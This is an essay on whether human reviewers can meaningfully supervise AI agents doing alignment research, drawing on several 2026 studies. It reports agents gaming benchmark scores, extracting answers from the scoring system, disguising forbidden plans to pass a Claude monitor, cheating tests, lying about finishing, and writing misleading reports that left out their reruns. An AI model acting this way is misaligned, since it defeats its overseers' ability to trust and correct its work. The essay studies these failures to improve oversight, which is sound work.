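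Proving a theorem is a *crisp* task, because experts can verify success and agree about it, while deciding what a research paper implies is *fuzzy*. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to supervise. People are very good at saying whether a picture shows a bus, for example, even though hardly anyone could define exactly what makes it show one. Supervision becomes difficult when people's judgements are wrong in a consistent direction, because additional reviewers will share the same bias.

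Bowkis and colleagues give an example from physics. Most nineteenth-century physicists accepted that light waves travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, although they had little evidence for it. They understood the theory and had real power to reject it, but the field abandoned it only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. The delay was acceptable because nothing terrible happened in the meantime.

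In alignment research, one such task is deciding what a measurement shows. A laboratory can't test a powerful system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models. Somebody has to judge how much these reveal about the system the laboratory wants to release.

A reviewer at the invented laboratory can confirm in three hours that a new training method raised the score on an honesty test. The code, data and statistics may all be in order. But the reviewer also needs to know whether a higher score means that a more capable model would be honest when it had something to gain by lying. The tracking condition requires a check that would come out differently if the model were dishonest, and perhaps nobody knows of one.

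### Ten papers and one assumption

Combining the evidence is another of these tasks. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next agent isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how training shapes a model's behaviour. If the theory is wrong, that undermines all ten.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a paper is reassuring 90% of the time if the next agent is safe and 30% of the time if it is scheming. Each reassuring paper then triples the odds that the agent is safe. Ten independent reassuring papers multiply those odds by $3^{10}$, or 59,049. A laboratory that started with a 20% estimate of scheming would lower it to about one in 236,000.

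Now suppose there is a chance $\varepsilon$ that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers come out reassuring 90% of the time whether or not the agent is scheming. If the papers are otherwise independent, $n$ reassuring papers multiply the odds of safety by

$$\frac{0.9^n}{(1-\varepsilon)\,0.3^n+\varepsilon\,0.9^n}$$

With $\varepsilon = 10\%$, this is 2.5 for one paper, 7.5 for three and almost exactly 10 for ten. It cannot exceed $1/\varepsilon$, so a thousand more papers of the same kind would add practically nothing. The chance of scheming after ten papers is 2.4%, more than 5,000 times the first estimate.

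The mistake is in how somebody combined the papers, so a reviewer could read every one with perfect care and find nothing wrong. The laboratory could keep the combination simple by basing its assessment on a few key papers, but if an agent chose them, the assessment would depend on the agent's judgement about which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues think safety engineers' methods for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another may help, but these methods work only for dependencies that somebody has thought of.

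### Why an agent's errors may be harder to spot

Human research has all these problems too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect them to be worse in agents' research, and the most important is *optimisation pressure*. Developers train agents partly on whether people approve of their work, so training removes the errors that people recognise and leaves the others.

The invented laboratory had 12 seriously wrong reports a week, and careful reading caught 60% of them. Suppose nine contain errors that a careful reader can recognise, and reviewers catch 80% of those nine. The other three contain errors that no reviewer recognises. The laboratory then trains its agents to avoid whatever the reviewers reject, which reduces the number of reports with recognisable errors from nine a week to one.

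| Errors in an average week | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| Recognisable | 9 | 1 |
| Unrecognisable | 3 | 3 |
| Caught by reviewers | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Missed by reviewers | 4.8 | 3.2 |

The research has improved, but the reviewers now reject one-ninth as many reports, while the number of errors they miss has fallen by only a third. A manager who judged the agents by rejections would think them far more reliable than they are. The reviewers would also do as well as before on planted errors, if those errors were all of recognisable kinds. And if the laboratory doubled its output because of this improvement, it would miss 6.4 errors a week, more than it did at the start.

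Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers aren't looking for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the experiment's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one agent share the same training and can repeat a mistake across hundreds of projects. Agents also produce more work than people do, which pressures reviewers to hurry. Eventually agents may offer arguments that no human can follow. If agents start designing the measures of alignment as well as optimising against them, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that uses it.

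These reasons are mostly predictions. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how many errors survive review, and the errors they cite in current models are ones that somebody noticed. Given impossible coding tasks, for instance, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. These results show that agents present bad work as good, but not that careful people miss it. Optimisation pressure is the most convincing reason because it follows from how developers train models, but the size of its effect is unknown.

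### Judging the process as well as the output

People often accept work that they can't fully check. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Joe Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes two ways of evaluating such work. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone can read it and try to follow the physics (*output-focused* evaluation) or ask who wrote and reviewed it (*process-focused* evaluation). Most real judgements combine the two. A detective may believe an alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because the suspect seems unlikely to be able to invent such a good story. The same story would be very weak evidence if the suspect were superintelligent and so better able to invent it.

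Reviewers of human research rely on process more than they may realise. They usually have good reason to think a colleague wants the result to be right, so they look for honest mistakes rather than tricks. They know less about what an agent's training has taught it to aim for. Three hours of reading therefore justify less confidence in an agent's report than in an identical one from a colleague, even though the reviewer's influence, as measured by planted errors, would be the same.

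A laboratory can gather process evidence about agents, for example through certification by performance, which gives an agent tasks with known answers. Carlsmith also suggests training an AI on physics problems of one difficulty and testing it on somewhat harder ones, to learn how well it would do on problems too hard for people to check. Tools that reveal what an AI is trying to do could also help. If people knew that an agent was doing its best, they could stop looking for tricks, though it could still share its teachers' blind spots.

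Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues, partly because of how he divides up research. Some research can be judged by whether a number goes up. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, experiments and mathematics keep people's judgement in check, and people have a good record of evaluating such work. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting, people have little to rely on except their own thinking, and their record is much weaker. Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment research in normal science, and expects agents that do it well to help people evaluate the rest.

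Bowkis and colleagues would reply that an ordinary experiment already involves judgements about what to look for and how to interpret the results, and that a safety assessment inherits them all. The disagreement is mainly about how much of the final decision rests on judgements that no experiment will test until after release. Good reviewers should be able to manage if it is a small part, but if it is most of the decision, their influence over everything else won't help much.

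### Nine agents and one score

Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, in which AI agents far outscored two human researchers, used the kind of alignment research that is easiest to check. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents a strong model to train and only a weaker model to teach it. The weaker model stands in for people, and the strong model for the AI systems that people may one day have to supervise.

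The student had to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. The measure, *performance gap recovered*, compares the student's accuracy with two reference points:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{weak teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy after training on correct answers} - \text{weak teacher's accuracy}}$$

If the teacher were right 60% of the time and a properly trained student 80%, a score of 0.23 would mean 64.6% accuracy and a score of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

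The two researchers got their 0.23 by tuning four earlier methods, and the agents reached 0.97 within five days. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they started with the researchers' code and could submit answers for scoring without limit, but those advantages alone can't explain such a large difference.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct. It told the student to choose that answer and ignored the teacher.
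- When the task was to predict whether a program worked, agents ran the program and read off the result.
- Agents trained many near-identical models that differed only in their random starting point, kept the luckiest, and built on it.
- Agents extracted correct answers from the scoring system. They submitted the same predictions twice with one answer changed, and saw which version scored higher.

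None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. When they patched the experiment, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten in hundreds of hours. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), people detected and disqualified the offending entries.

People could do this because they knew what the score was for. They could see from the method that if it never uses the weak teacher, it can't show anything about learning from weak teachers, however well it scores. Their influence was real and improved the result, but it depended on the tricks being easy to recognise once somebody looked. Anthropic concludes that people must inspect the agents' methods as well as their results.

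Some of the 97% may still be specific to the test. The agents had consulted it so often that Wen and colleagues describe it as essentially a validation set, which researchers use for tuning. The team therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new subjects. The better one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at code.

The researchers then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method. The technical report calls it one of the top methods, but it had scored 0.78 and another had scored 0.93. The report also suggests that the researchers may have failed to get usable signals from the larger model. The production result is therefore weak evidence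 that the agents' best idea doesn't work at scale, and somebody who based a safety assessment on company summaries would give it too much weight.

### Ten alignment failures

In a later and broader Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each behaviour, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them and sharing their findings. The score combined three to five public tests, and neglecting any one of them brought it to zero.

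Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the behaviour. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This trial resembles the plan that worries Bowkis and colleagues, in which one AI system aligns a more capable one.

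For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20%. The best agent method beat the best human proposal by a much smaller margin, 20%. The 28 researchers in the whole study had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each behaviour. Chen and colleagues accept that this wasn't a direct comparison.

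This time an AI system did most of the checking. The agents produced 1,601 methods, more than people could have rerun. A Claude monitor read each method's code beforehand, and another scanned the agents' records afterwards and found cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In two-thirds of these, the agents tried to rerun the same model until it got a good result by chance. In others, they disguised a forbidden plan so that the monitor would approve it. None of the reported methods came from an attempt that the monitor had flagged.

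Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, since the agents still tend to reveal plans to cheat in their written reasoning. But the agents and the monitor were the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and a related Claude model conducted and judged the behavioural audits. This is the shared training that Bowkis and colleagues warn about. The public tests provide some protection, because many of them use fixed scoring rules instead of Claude's opinion.

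Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues and argue that their own setting is safer, because fixes are tested against an objective benchmark. But the benchmark shows only whether the score went up. People still have to judge whether the score measures deception and what else changed. For example, Anthropic's summary says the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but the technical appendix shows that instruction-following scores fell for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them. These methods passed because the test was too small for a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points to be statistically significant. The appendix accurately describes the check as ruling out a collapse. A reviewer could approve every number in the study and still believe the summary's stronger claim that capabilities did not degrade.

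### Research without a score to climb

Agents have done much worse when they had to choose the question's details and judge their own progress. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a training method as good as one in a recent human paper they had never seen. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying earlier methods, and Fable's method achieved no improvement.

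Their write-ups gave a different impression. Both models had rerun almost the same training many times, which lets chance make a useless method look good, and their records show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both described their methods at length without making clear that the methods did little or already existed. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", which is what makes them a hard case for a reviewer. Checking each sentence for truth wouldn't have been enough. Epoch's researchers found the problem by reading the agents' records and checking each result themselves. (Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but still didn't match it.)

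*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question, and they did all the engineering without help. The original authors, who were the best-informed reviewers available, then graded the results. They rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, partly because the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, so the exact scores may be too harsh. But repeating one experiment with a different model produced nearly all the same failings.

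The agents had also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and didn't rethink their approach. The AI reviewers' criticism was good but had too little influence, whereas the human authors could reject the work. Both experiments therefore support keeping people in charge of accepting results.

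They don't show that ordinary reviewers would do as well. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study were authors who had spent months on the same questions and already had answers. A laboratory automates research to get answers it doesn't have, so it will seldom have a reviewer like that. Ordinary expert review is much less dependable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees. About half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. Reviewers who read only the finished paper are at a further disadvantage. Carnegie Mellon researchers found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers and drew attention to the limits of such checks, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*.

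### A proof too long to read

Mathematics offers a case in which people could trust a piece of AI research without reading most of it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. It states that for every complex number $s$ other than $-2, -4, -6$ and so on,

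$$\zeta(s) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $\zeta$ is a particular function, the Riemann zeta function.

The proof was 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take 590 days. But Alpöge released it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, used further computer checks to confirm both this proof and a 76,000-line version that had appeared on 25 November.

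A proof checker works through a proof and accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier steps. It makes no difference whether the author was brilliant, careless or dishonest. This is output-focused evaluation at its strongest, and it needs almost no trust in the process that produced the proof. People still have a few things to check:

- **The statement.** The final line has to express the Riemann hypothesis, and the definitions beneath it have to be the usual ones. A checker would just as readily accept a correct proof about the wrong function.
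- **The assumptions.** The proof must not rely on an extra axiom or on a step that the author has marked as true without proving it.
- **The checker.** The program that checks the steps has to work properly, which is a reason to run more than one.

These tasks need expertise, but they are tiny compared with checking 17 million lines. Nobody had to approve the individual steps. A standard requiring a person to understand and approve each part of the research would have rejected a proof that several independent checks had confirmed.

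Most alignment findings don't allow such a check. Researchers have no formal definition of honesty comparable to the definition of the zeta function, and whether a model is honest depends on how it behaves in situations that nobody has listed. The evidence comes from samples of behaviour, so it can make a conclusion more or less likely but can't prove it. A program can still verify some things, such as that a test set doesn't overlap with the training data, and researchers may be able to prove that a piece of software has a certain property. A laboratory should automate these checks wherever it can, to leave its reviewers more time.

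But the hard part of alignment is checking the statement, which was the easy part of the Riemann case. Mathematicians had agreed on what the hypothesis meant long before Alpöge and Claude proved it. Alignment researchers can usually confirm that a score rose from 60 to 80, but they may still disagree about whether the model is any safer.

### What reviewers can still contribute

Defenders of human control can accept almost all of this and still argue that control is necessary, even if it isn't sufficient. Someone has to choose the agents' goals, notice when a high score doesn't reflect those goals, and decide whether to release the next system. The Riemann proof is only a partial exception, because people had chosen the question in advance.

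The experiments give this reply solid support. People caught Wen and colleagues' agents gaming the score, Epoch's researchers saw through misleading write-ups, and people in Kirgis and colleagues' study rejected papers that didn't deserve acceptance. A laboratory without such people would have believed the scores, write-ups and papers. But none of these experiments could count the errors that everyone missed, and all of them involved a known score, method or answer. They show that people with real influence catch a good deal of bad research when they have a firm basis for comparison. A safety assessment for a new kind of system provides much less of one.

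A standard could allow for this by requiring reviewers to state what they couldn't check. For the honesty experiment, a signature might cover the claim that the score rose on three named tests, and explicitly exclude the claim that the model is more honest in general. Barrett and colleagues' personal understanding statements already include a list of what the decision-maker doesn't understand. Each report in a body of evidence could likewise list the assumptions it shares with others. If reviewers gave a shared assumption a one in ten chance of being false, then by the earlier calculation, 50 reports that relied on it should be treated as raising the odds of safety at most tenfold.

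Reviewers can list only the limits they know about, and the errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues are mostly ones that nobody suspects. Experiments could reveal some of these errors. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts work that experts can easily judge, or having people and agents work on research problems whose answers are known but too recent for the agents to have learned. They also suggest telling an agent to hide errors in a set of papers, to see which kinds survive different methods of review. A laboratory could then report how many errors its reviewers miss and how many they catch. But these tests all use questions with known answers, so applying the results to questions without known answers would again require judgement.

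A company that stated its reviewers' limits honestly might be unable to support a claim that its next model was safe. Its managers would dislike this, and competitors who disclosed less would look more confident. But everyone could see a gap in the evidence that would otherwise have been an unnoticed error, and the company would have to delay the release or openly accept the risk.
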